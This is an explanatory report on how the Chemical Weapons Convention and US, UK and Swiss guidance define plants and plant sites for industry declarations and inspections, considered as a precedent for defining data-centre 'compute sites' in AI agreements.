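# The "plant site" in Chemical Weapons Convention industry declarations, and whether a "compute site" could be defined the same way

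## The Chemical Weapons Convention and what it asks industry to declare

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 29 April 1997, commits its member states never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any they hold. Inspectors check that members comply. Every year, governments must also report civilian chemical factories whose dealings in certain chemicals exceed set quantities. The unit they report is the "plant site", which roughly means neighbouring plants under one operational control, together with the infrastructure they share. Some people who design international rules for artificial intelligence would like states to report the data centres where companies build AI systems, and they would need to define what counts as one site of computing. The plant site is a natural precedent, since states have worked with it for almost thirty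 years.

The Convention's ban does not depend on any list of chemicals. In February 2026 five European governments said they had concluded that Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in 2024, had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin from a Central and South American frog. Epibatidine is on none of the Convention's lists. But the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that runs the treaty, said that any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon under the Convention if someone uses it to kill or harm through its toxicity, whether it came from an animal or a laboratory (*Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2026).

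The Convention defines chemical weapons by purpose, which is hard to judge from outside a factory. Phosgene caused most of the gas deaths of the First World War, and today manufacturers use thousands of tonnes of it to make foams and hard plastics. No government would agree to give it up. The treaty therefore lets states make and use toxic chemicals for peaceful ends, and in return they accept reporting and inspection. *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a UK government guide for firms that may receive inspectors, describes the aim as preventing the diversion of such chemicals into weapons. It also describes inspections as a way to build confidence between states and deter cheating, which is a more modest aim than catching every cheat.

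### Who does what

The Convention places its duties on states, which must pass national laws to carry it out. Companies have obligations under those laws but none to the OPCW. In Britain the law is the Chemical Weapons Act 1996. Each member also runs a National Authority, the government office that collects companies' figures and deals with the OPCW. Britain's is in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) describes the National Authority as the sole official institution entitled to share information with OPCW staff.

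The OPCW has three parts. All member states sit in the Conference of the States Parties, which meets yearly and sets the budget. A smaller Executive Council supervises the work between meetings. The Technical Secretariat employs the inspectors and receives the declarations.

This arrangement is weak where national law is incomplete. By November 2025, the OPCW counted 131 members with comprehensive legislation and 62 with partial measures or none. A government in the second group may have no legal power to make a company report, even if it is willing to pass the figures on. The problem is limited because many of those countries have little chemical industry.

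### The classes of chemicals

For reporting purposes the Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, or Schedules, by the danger they pose and the commercial use they have.

Schedule 1 covers chemicals that have been used as weapons, or clearly could be, and have almost no peaceful use. One is VX, the nerve agent used to kill the half-brother of North Korea's leader in 2017. Schedule 2 covers toxic chemicals and precursors (ingredients for making other chemicals) that have some commercial use, but not on a vast scale. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and textile dyes, and Iraq bought it in the 1980s to make mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals, such as phosgene, that have been used in warfare or weapons production and also have a large legitimate market.

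Below the Schedules is a very broad class, the discrete organic chemicals (DOCs), which includes all identifiable carbon compounds with a few exceptions. Acetone, the solvent in nail-varnish remover, is a DOC, though it is not considered a weapon. The UK government attributes the interest in factories that make DOCs to their "versatile production capabilities", meaning that equipment that makes one organic chemical may be able to make a toxic one. Unscheduled DOCs that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, called PSF chemicals, get closer attention under the treaty because many nerve agents and mustard agents contain those elements. The sweetener saccharin is a PSF chemical because it contains sulfur. Sites in this broad class are called "other chemical production facilities".

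Members can change the Schedules, and did so after the 2018 attack with a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. The 2022 revision of the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2013) records that three families of chemicals and one individual chemical were added to Schedule 1. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the consolidated treaty text, dates the change to 7 June 2020.

The class of chemical determines which activities must be declared and how intrusive inspections can be. The notice periods and time limits in the table come from UK government guidance for companies, and the inspection counts come from the OPCW.

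| Class | Example | Activity that counts | Minimum notice | Longest inspection | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | VX | Production | 24 hours before arrival in the country | No limit | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | Production, processing or consumption | 48 hours before arrival at the site | 96 hours | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | Production | 120 hours before arrival at the site | 24 hours | 10 |
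| Other chemical production facilities | Acetone, saccharin | Production by synthesis | 120 hours before arrival at the site | 24 hours | 130 |

A factory that only buys phosgene and uses it up has no Schedule 3 site to declare, but one that does the same with thiodiglycol may have a Schedule 2 site.

### One declaration through a year

A hypothetical ink maker in the north of England buys thiodiglycol and consumes it in its process. In January the firm adds up what it used over the previous calendar year. If the total is above the declaration threshold, it reports to the National Authority, which has 90 days from the end of that year to send the state's declaration to The Hague. In the autumn the firm forecasts its use for the next year, and the state must declare that forecast at least 60 days before the new year begins. A later change of plan needs its own notice, five days before the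 activity starts.

A firm's figures reach the OPCW in two forms. The site declaration gives the site's name, location and activities. The aggregate national data give the country's yearly totals for each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical, without identifying individual firms. The OPCW has handled declarations through a dedicated electronic system since 2020, though it still accepts paper. Its non-binding handbook for National Authorities covers paper submissions in some detail, including a ban on red paper because it scans badly.

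For most classes, a declared site is subject to routine inspection only if it exceeds a second, higher figure, the inspection threshold. For thiodiglycol the threshold is ten tonnes a year, and the ink maker exceeds it if one of its plants passed that amount in any of the three previous calendar years, or is expected to in the next. The Secretariat can then select the site, using an algorithm that weighs the risk suggested by the declared data and whether and when inspectors last came. The UK government says that inspectors visit a British Schedule 2 site every three or four years on average, and a Schedule 1 site every two or three. It declines to give an estimate for the other classes.

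When the OPCW selects the ink maker for inspection, it notifies the National Authority, which immediately telephones the company, usually reaching the person who files the declaration. British officials meet the two to four inspectors at the airport and stay with them throughout the visit. The company begins with a briefing of up to three hours. The briefing is important because the declaration does not describe the site's layout and processes, and the inspectors arrive knowing little or nothing about them. The company shows them a map with the declared areas marked and describes the laboratories, warehouses and waste treatment that support the plants. The inspectors then walk the plant and go through the records to verify that the declared data are consistent, that nobody is making undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, and that no scheduled chemical is going to a prohibited purpose. They have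 up to 96 hours for the inspection and another day to write their report.

A factory below every threshold never enters this cycle. It could still face a challenge inspection, which any member can request at any site in another member state, declared or not, on 12 hours' notice. No state has ever requested one, according to the UK government. In practice, undeclared sites mostly go uninspected, so it matters a good deal where the thresholds lie and how quantities are counted towards them.

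### Why a threshold needs a rule for adding up

Suppose a treaty requires a declaration from anyone who makes more than 100 tonnes of a certain solvent in a year. A firm has three buildings that make 40 tonnes each. Two face each other across a yard and the third is on the far side of town.

If the 100-tonne threshold applies to each building separately, the firm has nothing to declare. If the two neighbouring buildings are counted together, their total is 80 tonnes, which is still below the threshold. If everything the firm owns is counted, the total is 120 tonnes and exceeds it. Whether the firm has to declare the solvent therefore depends on which buildings are counted together, and the threshold alone doesn't specify that.

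A threshold rule must specify a place, a period and which chemicals to add together. Without a fixed period, it would be unclear whether to add 60 tonnes in December to 60 in January. The rule must also settle whether to combine two similar solvents. The Convention uses the calendar year throughout, but it adds up some quantities over the whole plant site and counts others plant by plant. It also combines different chemicals for some thresholds but not for others. The common summary that the treaty sums production over the site is therefore only partly true.

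### Members, sites and inspections now

The Convention had 193 member states in November 2025, and four countries were outside it. Member states have declared thousands of industrial sites, most of them in the category "other chemical production facilities". The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025, so any one site in that category is likely to go a long time without an inspection.

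In 2014 the Conference set a target of 241 industry inspections a year, but the Secretariat had to cut the programme during the COVID-19 pandemic. The budget decision approved 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027 (OPCW, 2025).

Those plans now look doubtful. In March 2026 the Director-General warned that rising travel costs and restrictions in several countries might make the 2026 plan unfeasible. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported on 23 November that the organisation was missing a quarter of its yearly budget of €83 million, largely because the United States had not paid in full. The new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operational activities would pause in December. It is not yet clear how many factory visits the pause will prevent.

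### Terms from AI computing

Developers make an AI model through a *training run*, a very large calculation over a body of data that adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well. The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic steps it takes, counted in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations.

An *AI chip* is a processor that does many of these steps in parallel. Computing capacity is usually measured against Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022 that can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. An *H100-equivalent* is that much capacity, so a chip three times as fast counts as three. A *data centre* is a building or campus that houses computers and supplies them with power and cooling. A *cluster* is a set of chips connected by a network fast enough for them to work on one job. One data centre can hold several clusters, and one cluster can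 spread over several buildings.

FLOP measure work done, much as tonnes measure the amount of a chemical made. H100-equivalents measure capacity, which is closer to the size of a factory's reactors than to its yearly output. Ten thousand H100s running at full speed for 100 days would perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP (10⁴ chips × 10¹⁵ operations a second × 8.64 million seconds), though real runs reach only part of that speed. Some proposals for international agreements on AI would use both measures. States would declare sites that hold more than a set number of H100-equivalents, and would report or forbid training runs above a set number of FLOP.

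## Unit, plant and plant site in the treaty text

The Chemical Weapons Convention's article on civilian industry places duties on "facilities". Paragraph 6 of Part I of the Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, which officials usually call the Verification Annex, defines a facility as a unit, a plant or a plant site. A plant site contains one or more plants, and a plant contains one or more units, so a facility could be anything from one reactor to a works the size of a small town.

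A unit is the set of equipment, including vessels, "necessary for the production, processing or consumption of a chemical". The treaty defines these terms elsewhere. Producing a chemical means forming it by a chemical reaction. Processing it means treating it physically, such as by blending or purifying, without turning it into a different chemical. Consuming it means turning it into a different chemical by a reaction. A reactor with its feed tank, pumps and receiving vessel would be a unit.

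The Annex defines a plant as "a relatively self-contained area, structure or building containing one or more units", together with its own "auxiliary and associated infrastructure", such as a small laboratory.

The treaty defines a plant site as "the local integration of one or more plants" that are "under one operational control". Roughly, this means that the plants stand together and one management runs them. The site also includes any layers of management between the plants and whoever controls them, as well as "common infrastructure" such as a central warehouse.

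An engineer can identify a unit from a process diagram, but has to look at the buildings to identify the plant. Identifying the plant site also requires the company's organisation chart. Two people can therefore agree on all the equipment in a factory and still disagree about how many plants it has.

The treaty's terms are easy to confuse because people often call a whole factory a plant. The Annex gives alternative names in brackets, including "works" and "factory" for the plant site and "workshop" for the plant. Even so, a building or area that a company calls its "Resin Plant" may count as several plants under the treaty.

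### Telling a plant from a unit

That last example comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that advises American companies on their declarations. In *"Plant" & "Plant Site" Delineation* (2006), the Bureau tries to make the treaty's terms usable. US regulations copy the definitions from the Convention, and the Bureau points out that several phrases they depend on, including "relatively self-contained", are undefined. It doubts that any single guide could fit every American site.

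The Bureau lists mistaking units for plants among the common errors in declarations. It sees this most often at multipurpose plants, where one building houses many reactors that operators switch between products, making each in separate batches. A company that makes a declared chemical in one string of reactors is tempted to declare only that string as the plant. The Bureau considers this wrong because the building is relatively self-contained, so the plant is generally the whole building, including reactors never used for the declared chemical.

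The choice can determine whether a site is open to routine inspection. Suppose the ink maker has two production lines in one building, and each consumes six tonnes of thiodiglycol a year. If the building is the plant, its 12 tonnes exceed the ten-tonne threshold for inspection. If the firm could treat each line as a plant, neither would reach the threshold.

Companies make the same error in another form at plants that run continuously and make only one product, where they declare only the units that make the controlled chemical. According to the Bureau, the declared plant also includes the upstream and downstream units in the same self-contained structure, even if they never handle the chemical.

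A building also remains one plant when it handles more than one class of chemical. In May 1997, less than three weeks after the Convention entered into force, its members agreed on the term "mixed plant" for a plant that falls under the rules for more than one class. The OPCW's handbook gives the example of a multipurpose plant that makes Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals, either on one line at different times or on several lines at once. The state declares it as one plant under every set of rules that applies. The Bureau treats a production line the same way when its first unit makes a Schedule 3 chemical and its second unit consumes that chemical to make a Schedule 2 chemical.

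Where one plant ends and another begins can also change how a company's activity is classified under the treaty. Under a 2003 decision, production covers all the steps in any units of the same plant, including purifying and distilling the product. Distilling in a separate plant counts as processing under the handbook. For Schedule 3 chemicals, plants declare only production, so a separate plant that only purified the product would have no activity of its own to declare.

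It is hard to say how often companies or governments confuse plants with units, because the Bureau gives no count. The OPCW's handbook defines plant site and plant in its list of terms common to most industrial declarations, but the list has no entry for unit, so an official working from it would learn that a plant contains "one or more units" without learning what a unit is. There is a fair reason for the omission, since the handbook's summary of thresholds counts quantities by plant, plant site or country, never by unit, and so nobody has to declare a unit as such.

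Companies gain less than they might expect from defining a plant narrowly. Declarations of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 plants include product group codes, standard labels for the kinds of goods a plant makes. The codes must cover everything the declared plant makes, as well as the controlled chemical. In the Bureau's view, a company that divides its building into parts, each with its own codes, only has more to prove when inspectors check that its activities match its declaration.

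#### A new wing on an old building

Most buildings are easy to classify, but extensions can be difficult. The Bureau considers a factory that adds a wing to an existing building. If the company fully integrates the old and new parts, it has probably just enlarged its plant. There might be two plants if the new part is recognisably a separate structure that only shares a wall with the old one, or if each wing has its own operations crew and foreman. The Bureau qualifies all of these answers and wants each case judged individually.

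The treaty defines a plant in terms of areas, structures and buildings, and mentions layers of management only in its definition of a plant site. Looking for a foreman to decide whether two wings are separate plants is reasonable, since people who run a place independently usually also keep it physically apart, but it is the Bureau's addition to the text. Another government could look only at the walls and doors and count one plant where the Bureau would count two. If the ink maker's lines stood in two such wings, that difference alone would move the firm across the inspection threshold.

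### The plant's infrastructure and the site's infrastructure

Both definitions end with a list of example supporting facilities, introduced by "such as", so a site without a medical centre is still a plant site. The table below compares the two lists by function.

| Function | Listed for the plant | Listed for the plant site |
|---|---|---|
| Administration | Small administrative section | Administration and other offices |
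| Laboratories | Control or analytical laboratory | Central analytical laboratory; research and development laboratories |
| Medical care | First aid or a related medical section | Medical centre |
| Waste | Area for handling or treating effluent and waste | Central effluent and waste treatment area |
| Storage | Areas for storing and handling feedstock and products | Warehouse storage |
| Repairs | None | Repair and maintenance shops |
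| Utilities | None | Utilities |
| Records | Records of declared chemicals moving into, around and from the site | None |

Five functions appear in both the plant and plant site lists, and the entries differ mostly in size or in the word "central". Knowing that a building is a laboratory is therefore not enough to tell whether it belongs to the plant. To distinguish the two, the treaty calls the plant's infrastructure "auxiliary and associated" and the site's "common", but it does not explain either term.

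The Bureau offers a two-part test for whether a facility belongs to the plant's own infrastructure. The facility must be part of the plant's structure, or immediately adjacent and connected to it, and it must be associated with the plant's operations. Those operations need not be the declared ones. A laboratory inside the ink maker's building that tested only a varnish containing no thiodiglycol would still belong to the plant, because it is in the building and serves work done there.

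A central warehouse on the far side of the yard that stores drums of the declared chemical supports the declared activity, but it is neither part of the plant's building nor joined to it. The Bureau classes it as common infrastructure, so it belongs to the plant site and not to the plant. The Bureau's fictional example of a bad declaration lists the plant as "Building 39" together with a control room, a warehouse and a research centre, apparently because the declarant counted every place the chemical goes as part of the plant. If the warehouse and the research centre serve several plants, they are common infrastructure.

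Inspectors have freer access inside a declared Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 plant than in the shared parts of the site. A firm that mistakenly lists its warehouse as part of the plant therefore gives them more access to the warehouse than the treaty requires.

The Bureau's test is clearer than the treaty's wording but somewhat narrower. For example, a storage tank 50 metres from a production building might feed only that building, through a pipe. The tank is connected to the plant and clearly associated with it, but it is hardly "immediately adjacent", so on a strict reading of the test it is common infrastructure. The treaty allows a plant to be an "area", which could include the tank and the ground between it and the building. The Bureau calls its test a guideline, and a government might depart from it in a case like this.

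The Bureau has no matching test for common infrastructure. It describes such facilities as generally shared among several plants and does not specify whether they handle a declared chemical. The plant site has to include the common infrastructure that supports any of its plants, declared or not. If the ink maker had a second plant making something harmless, a repair shop that served only that plant would still be part of the declared site. The operator of the plants does not have to control the shared facilities, and on large complexes someone else often does.

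A plant site can have a single plant, since the definition requires only "one or more plants". The word "common" fits such a site awkwardly because no other plant shares the infrastructure. The Bureau nevertheless accepts that a facility there can be common infrastructure, provided it does not meet the test for the plant's own infrastructure. If the ink maker has one production building, with a detached warehouse and offices across the yard, the building is the plant and the whole group is the plant site. If the offices and storage were under the same roof as the reactors, the plant and the plant site would cover the same area.

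### How the wording came about

Governments negotiated the Convention at the Conference on Disarmament under a formal mandate dating from 1983. The definitions of unit, plant and plant site seem to have come late. A committee updated a working draft, the "rolling text", as talks went on. In the August 1991 version that the Conference published, the article of definitions has no entry for any of the three terms. Delegates were already using at least one of them, though. That same month Germany submitted a report on a trial inspection, with the phrase "a large chemical plant site" in its title.

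Five months later, the text of 20 January 1992 had the terms in the same article, under the heading "Definitions related to the chemical industry". The Conference on Disarmament (1992) issued that text with its committee's report. In the meantime, Pierre Canonne of France had led consultations, open to all delegations, on definitions for the chemical industry, and the wording was probably worked out in them.

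The January definition of a unit is the same as the treaty's, and its definition of a plant site is nearly the same. The main difference is that the January text had a fourth level above the plant site, the "Complex" (or "Combine"), defined as "an area comprising two or more autonomous plant sites". The drafters evidently expected that one stretch of industrial land could hold several separately managed plant sites. The treaty dropped the term, but the Bureau still needs "complex" for land on which different business groups run their own sites.

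The definition of a plant changed in smaller ways. In the January draft, the units in a plant could be "independent or interrelated". That phrase would have made clear that a multipurpose building with unrelated reactors could be a single plant. The treaty omits the phrase but doesn't require the units to be related, so the deletion probably changed nothing of substance. A small administrative "unit" and a medical "unit" also became "sections", probably because "unit" had a special meaning a few lines later.

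By 22 June the definitions had moved from the article to the annex on verification, and "Complex" was gone. The Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992), assembled by the committee's chairman, has paragraph 6 in almost its final form, with "facility" as the general word for all three levels. The Conference's 10 August revision repeats it. After that only grammar changed. Where both drafts refer to declared chemicals and "its" feedstock, the treaty has "their".

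Four days after the June draft, the chairman explained in the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992) that he wanted one simple structure for all classes of industrial chemicals, with states declaring plant sites and inspectors concentrating on plants. He argued that plant-by-plant declarations would give the Technical Secretariat fragments of information that were very hard to use, and that declaring by site would spare governments from listing every plant that makes ordinary organic chemicals. He wanted inspections to focus on plants because this would direct inspectors to the parts of a site that mattered and address the worry that they would interfere too much with industry.

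He chose the plant site as the thing to declare, but this did not settle the level at which quantities should be added up. The draft already counted some quantities across the whole site and others plant by plant, as the treaty does.

The chairman gave the distinction between plant site and plant as an example of how questions that looked technical "sometimes acquired a surprising political prominence". He wrote that it had led to "most intractable negotiating problems", but did not say who had disagreed or about what. He linked the smaller area to fears of interference, so delegations may well have been arguing about how much of a factory foreign inspectors would see. The argument seems to have ended by June, when he listed the part of the annex that contains the definitions as basically agreed.

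The record contains no explanation for the choice of words. The January text has footnotes on many disputed points but none on these definitions, and the chairman explained why there should be two levels but not why they were described this way. "Relatively self-contained", "associated" and "common" were in the January text and went into the treaty unchanged. The chairman also gave no reason for dropping "Complex". The term may have had no use once states were to declare plant sites and inspectors were to look at plants.

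## How operational control and local integration set the edge of a plant site

Under the Convention, plants form one plant site if they are locally integrated and under one operational control. The treaty doesn't define either phrase, and the OPCW's handbook repeats the definition without explaining them. Where a government draws the site's edge affects how much production counts towards site-wide thresholds and which buildings inspectors can ask about.

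The solvent maker from the first section has two buildings facing each other across a yard and a third on the far side of town. Local integration determines whether the third building is part of the same plant site as the others. The two facing buildings could be under different management, so operational control determines whether they form one site.

### Climbing the organisation chart

In its 2006 bulletin for American companies, the Bureau of Industry and Security calls operational control the most important element in setting the boundary of a plant site. In its view, the operator is probably whoever is responsible for budgets, profits or costs, production planning and decisions for a group of plants, including plants that handle no declared chemical. At a large complex, the operator may be a business group with a name like "Worldwide Urethane Group". A plant supervisor is probably too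 junior to be the operator, and would be one of the "intermediate administrative levels" that the treaty places under the operator.

The Bureau turns this into a four-step method. Suppose the ink maker that uses thiodiglycol is now one division of a chemical group and shares a fenced complex with the group's resin, detergent and farm-chemical divisions.

1. The company identifies the declared plant. Here it is the whole ink building.
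2. It moves up the organisation chart until it finds the level that meets all the criteria for operational control. The shift foreman and the building manager both work to a schedule that someone else sets. The head of the ink division sets it, holds the budget and answers for the profit, so operational control lies with the division.
3. It moves back down and lists every plant in the complex under the division head. The division also has a varnish plant and a pigment plant there, which never touch thiodiglycol. Both belong to the site.
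4. It adds the common infrastructure that supports any of those three plants, such as the central warehouse and the effluent works, whoever runs it.

The Bureau compares setting the edge of a plant site to opening an umbrella. The slide goes up the shaft until the canopy opens, and every plant under the canopy is part of the site.

The comparison is a little misleading, because the Bureau has the slide go up to the "topmost level". In a chemical group that would be the chief executive, who also answers for budgets and profits, so all four divisions would form one site. But the Bureau's examples of operators are all business groups or divisions, so it evidently means the company to stop at the division. It's less clear where to stop when responsibilities are split, for example if headquarters sets the budget and the division plans production.

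A company has to use the same edge for every class of chemical. If the varnish plant made a Schedule 3 chemical, the division could not leave it out of its Schedule 2 site. Inspectors on a Schedule 2 visit could enter that plant only to resolve a related ambiguity.

### What counts as the same place

The Bureau takes local integration to mean that the plants are within one contiguous geographic site. In its example, a plant puts its product in drums and trucks them to another works across town. The second works is not part of the first site, even if one company owns both. The solvent maker's third building is therefore a separate site, and the firm has nothing to declare.

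The Bureau does not require integrated plants to depend on one another, through pipes or a shared supply of steam. The varnish plant could stand at the far end of the complex, exchange nothing with the ink building and still belong to the same site. A factory across town would be outside the site even if the ink building relied heavily on it. This makes the test fairly easy to apply, because inspectors can check a map more quickly than they can trace a flow of materials.

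The Bureau does not explain how large a gap breaks contiguity. If a public road runs through a works and a pipe bridge connects the two parts, a strict reader might count two sites.

British officials seem to allow more separation. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025) on DOCs mention a "non-contiguous part of the declared plant site separated by some distance". The phrase comes from a rule about storing intermediates, the chemicals a plant makes on the way to its final product. A company that stores an intermediate on site and later returns it to the same plant reports only the final DOC. If the company stores the intermediate in the separated part, officials treat it as off site because inspectors could not check its condition there, and the company must count the intermediate as well.

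This is weak evidence of a British policy on distance, since it was written to solve a storage problem. The UK government's guide to inspections omits the word "local" from its definition of a plant site. This is probably a mistake, because the notes for companies filling in declarations include it.

### Drawing lines inside a complex

A plant site can be smaller than the land inside the company's fence, and the Bureau warns against giving it a name that suggests otherwise. In the Bureau's fictional example, Happy Family Chemicals has a large complex in Springfield. If the plant site is only the company's Global Agrochemicals business, the declaration should use that name instead of "Springfield Plant". Otherwise, inspectors may arrive expecting to see the whole complex.

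Neighbouring businesses that supply each other can also look integrated. To decide whether they form one site, the Bureau asks whether a higher authority directs a unit's output or a parallel unit contracts for it. If the ink division buys binder from the resin division under a contract, the resin plant stays outside the ink site, even though one group owns both. If the head of the ink division could tell the resin plant what to make, the plant would probably be inside. In 2006 the Bureau described such tenants and contractual neighbours as increasingly common at large complexes.

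Some companies might prefer to declare small sites because they expect to have less to show inspectors. The Bureau doubts that anyone could easily justify declaring a complex with four distinct business groups as 20 plant sites. It also warns that inspectors may struggle to fulfil their mandate at a site drawn too narrowly, which can lead to arguments and unfavourable reports.

The Bureau adds that small sites are worse for the company, because inspectors could visit each of the 20 separately, while a good report on a larger site reduces the chance of a return visit. This argument depends on all 20 sites having enough declared activity to qualify for inspection. If a company could divide its complex so that most of the sites fell below the thresholds, it would have fewer inspections, and small sites would be in its interest. The Bureau would then have to rely on the definition of a plant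 site and on its insistence that companies be able to defend their boundaries.

It also calls for companies to use one organisational level across a complex. If one plant site is defined by a business group, another on the same complex should not be defined by a department within a group or by the management above all the groups. This stops a company from choosing whichever level suits each plant, but the company can still reorganise. If the group merged its ink and resin divisions, two plant sites would become one with no physical change to the plants.

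Neighbouring plant sites can also overlap. If an outside firm supplies steam to all four divisions, its boiler house is part of each division's site. The Bureau does not state this explicitly, but it follows from the fourth step.

The overlap does not affect the quantities as long as the shared facility makes or consumes nothing that counts towards a threshold. An effluent works could affect them, because under a 1997 decision recorded in the OPCW's handbook, a plant site must declare a Schedule 2 chemical that one of its plants consumes in waste disposal, if the quantity is above the threshold. Suppose an outside firm runs the shared effluent works and destroys the ink division's leftover thiodiglycol by a chemical reaction. The works could count as part of the ink division's site because it serves that site, or as a separate site because it looks like a plant with its own operator. The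 Bureau's method gives no way to choose between the two.

### Why ownership is not the test

The complex shows that one owner can have several plant sites. A single British site can also contain plants that other firms own or run. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025) on Schedule 2 chemicals have separate entries for the owner and operator of the site and of each declared plant. According to the notes, a plant might have a different operator because a sub-contractor or subsidiary runs it.

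Ownership would also be an unstable basis for a site, because companies often buy and sell factories. The United Kingdom's *The Changing Face of the Chemical Industry* (2003), a paper for the Convention's first review conference, gives the example of Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), which had made more than 50 deals since mid-1997, 40 of them disposals. If the edge of a site followed ownership, a sale could redraw it even when the same managers kept running the same reactors. However, a sale often brings a new operator, and the edge may then move because the operator has changed.

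The OPCW treats a change of owner as a change to a plant site's details. It recommends that governments keep the site's identifying code when ownership changes and explain any new code resulting from a merger or demerger, so that its staff can recognise a previously declared site and avoid an unnecessary inspection. Governments can report a new owner's name when the next declaration is due, but they must give separate notice of an additional declarable activity.

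Swiss rules also distinguish the company from the site. Companies must report production, processing and consumption for each works, but imports and exports for the company as a whole, according to *Kurzanleitung zur Erstellung der Abschlussmeldung 2025* (2025), a short guide from Labor Spiez, the federal laboratory that collects Swiss declarations.

Ownership is easier to prove than operational control. The UK government suggests that companies show inspectors who legally owns and operates the site with entries from the British company register, environmental permits and leases. These documents identify legal entities, and a business group inside a company is often not one, so a public register may not show it. For a site that covers only part of a complex, the Bureau suggests signs, material orders, contracts and organisation charts. The company writes many of these itself, so inspectors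 depend more on its own account of who is in charge.

### The fence line in current American guidance

The Bureau of Industry and Security's current web page for companies, *Lessons learned from industry inspections*, keeps much of the 2006 text. Operational control is still the key criterion and still does not necessarily mean ownership, and the list of an operator's responsibilities is almost the same. But the page adds that the fence or property line typically marks the edge of a plant site. A company with several independent business units on its land "can use" the operator test instead.

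The two texts give the same answer for a factory with one management inside one fence, but they differ for the chemical group's complex. The 2006 method divides it into four sites, whereas the web page seems to let the group declare the whole complex as one. A property line also marks who owns the land, which fits poorly with the statement that ownership is not the test.

The page does not explain the change of emphasis. It may describe only the usual American factory, since operational control is still the main criterion and companies are expected to support their boundaries with official documents. The 2006 bulletin is still the more useful guide to a complex because it explains how to identify the operator.

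### A Swiss definition based on location

The Schweizerischer Bundesrat's *Verordnung über die Kontrolle von Chemikalien mit ziviler und militärischer Verwendungsmöglichkeit* (2013), the Swiss ordinance that implements the Convention, defines a works as several plants that belong together locally, without mentioning an operator. For Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals, the declaration must name the firm that runs the works and the firm that runs each declared plant. One works can therefore contain plants run by different firms, though the ordinance assumes that a single firm runs the whole.

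Swiss officials may still apply the treaty's test, since the ordinance exists to implement the treaty. They presumably don't take "several plants" literally either, because a factory with one plant would then never count as a works. The table applies the wording of the American, British and Swiss texts to the same arrangements. The results are interpretations of that wording, and no government has ruled on these cases.

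| Arrangement | US bulletin, 2006 | US web page | British notes | Swiss ordinance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent divisions of one company inside one fence | Two sites | One site, or two if the company uses the operator test | Depends on the reading of "operational control" | One site |
| A second works across town, under the same division | Separate site | Separate site if it has its own fence | Perhaps a separated part of one site | Probably a separate site |
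| A sub-contractor runs one building inside the works | Separate site if the operator only contracts for its output | Probably one site | One site | One site |

These differences can determine whether a government has to declare anything. Suppose two neighbouring divisions each make 150 tonnes of ordinary DOCs a year. The declaration threshold is 200 tonnes for the whole plant site. Under the Swiss wording, the divisions form one site making 300 tonnes, which the state must declare. Under the 2006 American method, they are two sites, and neither reaches the threshold.

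### Industrial parks

The negotiators had in mind the industry of the late 1980s, which, according to the United Kingdom's 2003 paper, consisted mostly of large multinational companies with major plant sites. Companies then sold parts of these sites, leaving separate owners and operators inside the old boundary. The paper describes some large complexes as having effectively become "technology parks". Some of the plant sites inside them had very small boundaries and shared medical, engineering, waste and distribution services.

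British officials thought this had made site operations less transparent to inspectors. They considered access to the shared areas vital for checking declarations, and warned states not to interpret "plant site" in a way that artificially limited access. The paper doesn't give the number or names of the affected sites, so the size of the problem in 2003 is unclear.

The American method partly addresses the British concern. A firm cannot leave the park's effluent works out of its plant site merely because a landlord runs them, although inspectors can generally enter the works only to resolve a specific ambiguity. When a plant site occupies only part of a complex, the Bureau also recommends a tour of the entire complex, including a view of the shared facilities.

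When one company ran the whole park, its other plants belonged to the declared site, and inspectors could ask to see them if something was unclear. After the break-up, a plant run by a neighbouring company is outside the site, and inspectors can visit it routinely only if it belongs to another declared site that qualifies for inspection. No reading of "common infrastructure" restores the earlier access, because the neighbour's reactors serve only that company.

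The local integration criterion may also work less well if production spreads out. The OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board's Workshop on Trends in Chemical Production* (2017) records a talk by Sean Simpson, the founder of LanzaTech, a company that uses bacteria to turn waste gas from steel mills and other sources into fuels and chemicals. Simpson, who had a commercial interest in the forecast, expected such technology to make chemical production more distributed. Many small plants in different places would be many plant sites, even if one company ran them all. This shift would change few British declarations of DOCs at present, because the UK government's notes exclude biologically produced chemicals.

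### Contract manufacturing

Chemical companies often pay others to make things for them. Tang's *International Workshop on Trends in Chemical Production* (2017), a slide presentation to OPCW members by the vice-chair of the organisation's scientific advisers, defines two such arrangements. In custom manufacturing, a contractor makes a product to the customer's specification. In toll manufacturing, the customer also supplies the raw materials or half-finished goods, and the contractor processes them for a fee. A customer might do this because its own plants are full or it lacks the right equipment.

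A toll manufacturer may never own the chemical it makes for a customer. This should make no difference to the plant site, because the definition groups plants by who controls them. If the manufacturer plans the work, controls the costs and decides what happens in its building, the building is part of the manufacturer's site, not the customer's.

The definition suits a contractor with many customers, because the plant site includes all the neighbouring plants under the contractor's control, whatever each is making at the time. The United Kingdom described such contractors as making a wide range of chemicals in short runs and changing products as orders came in.

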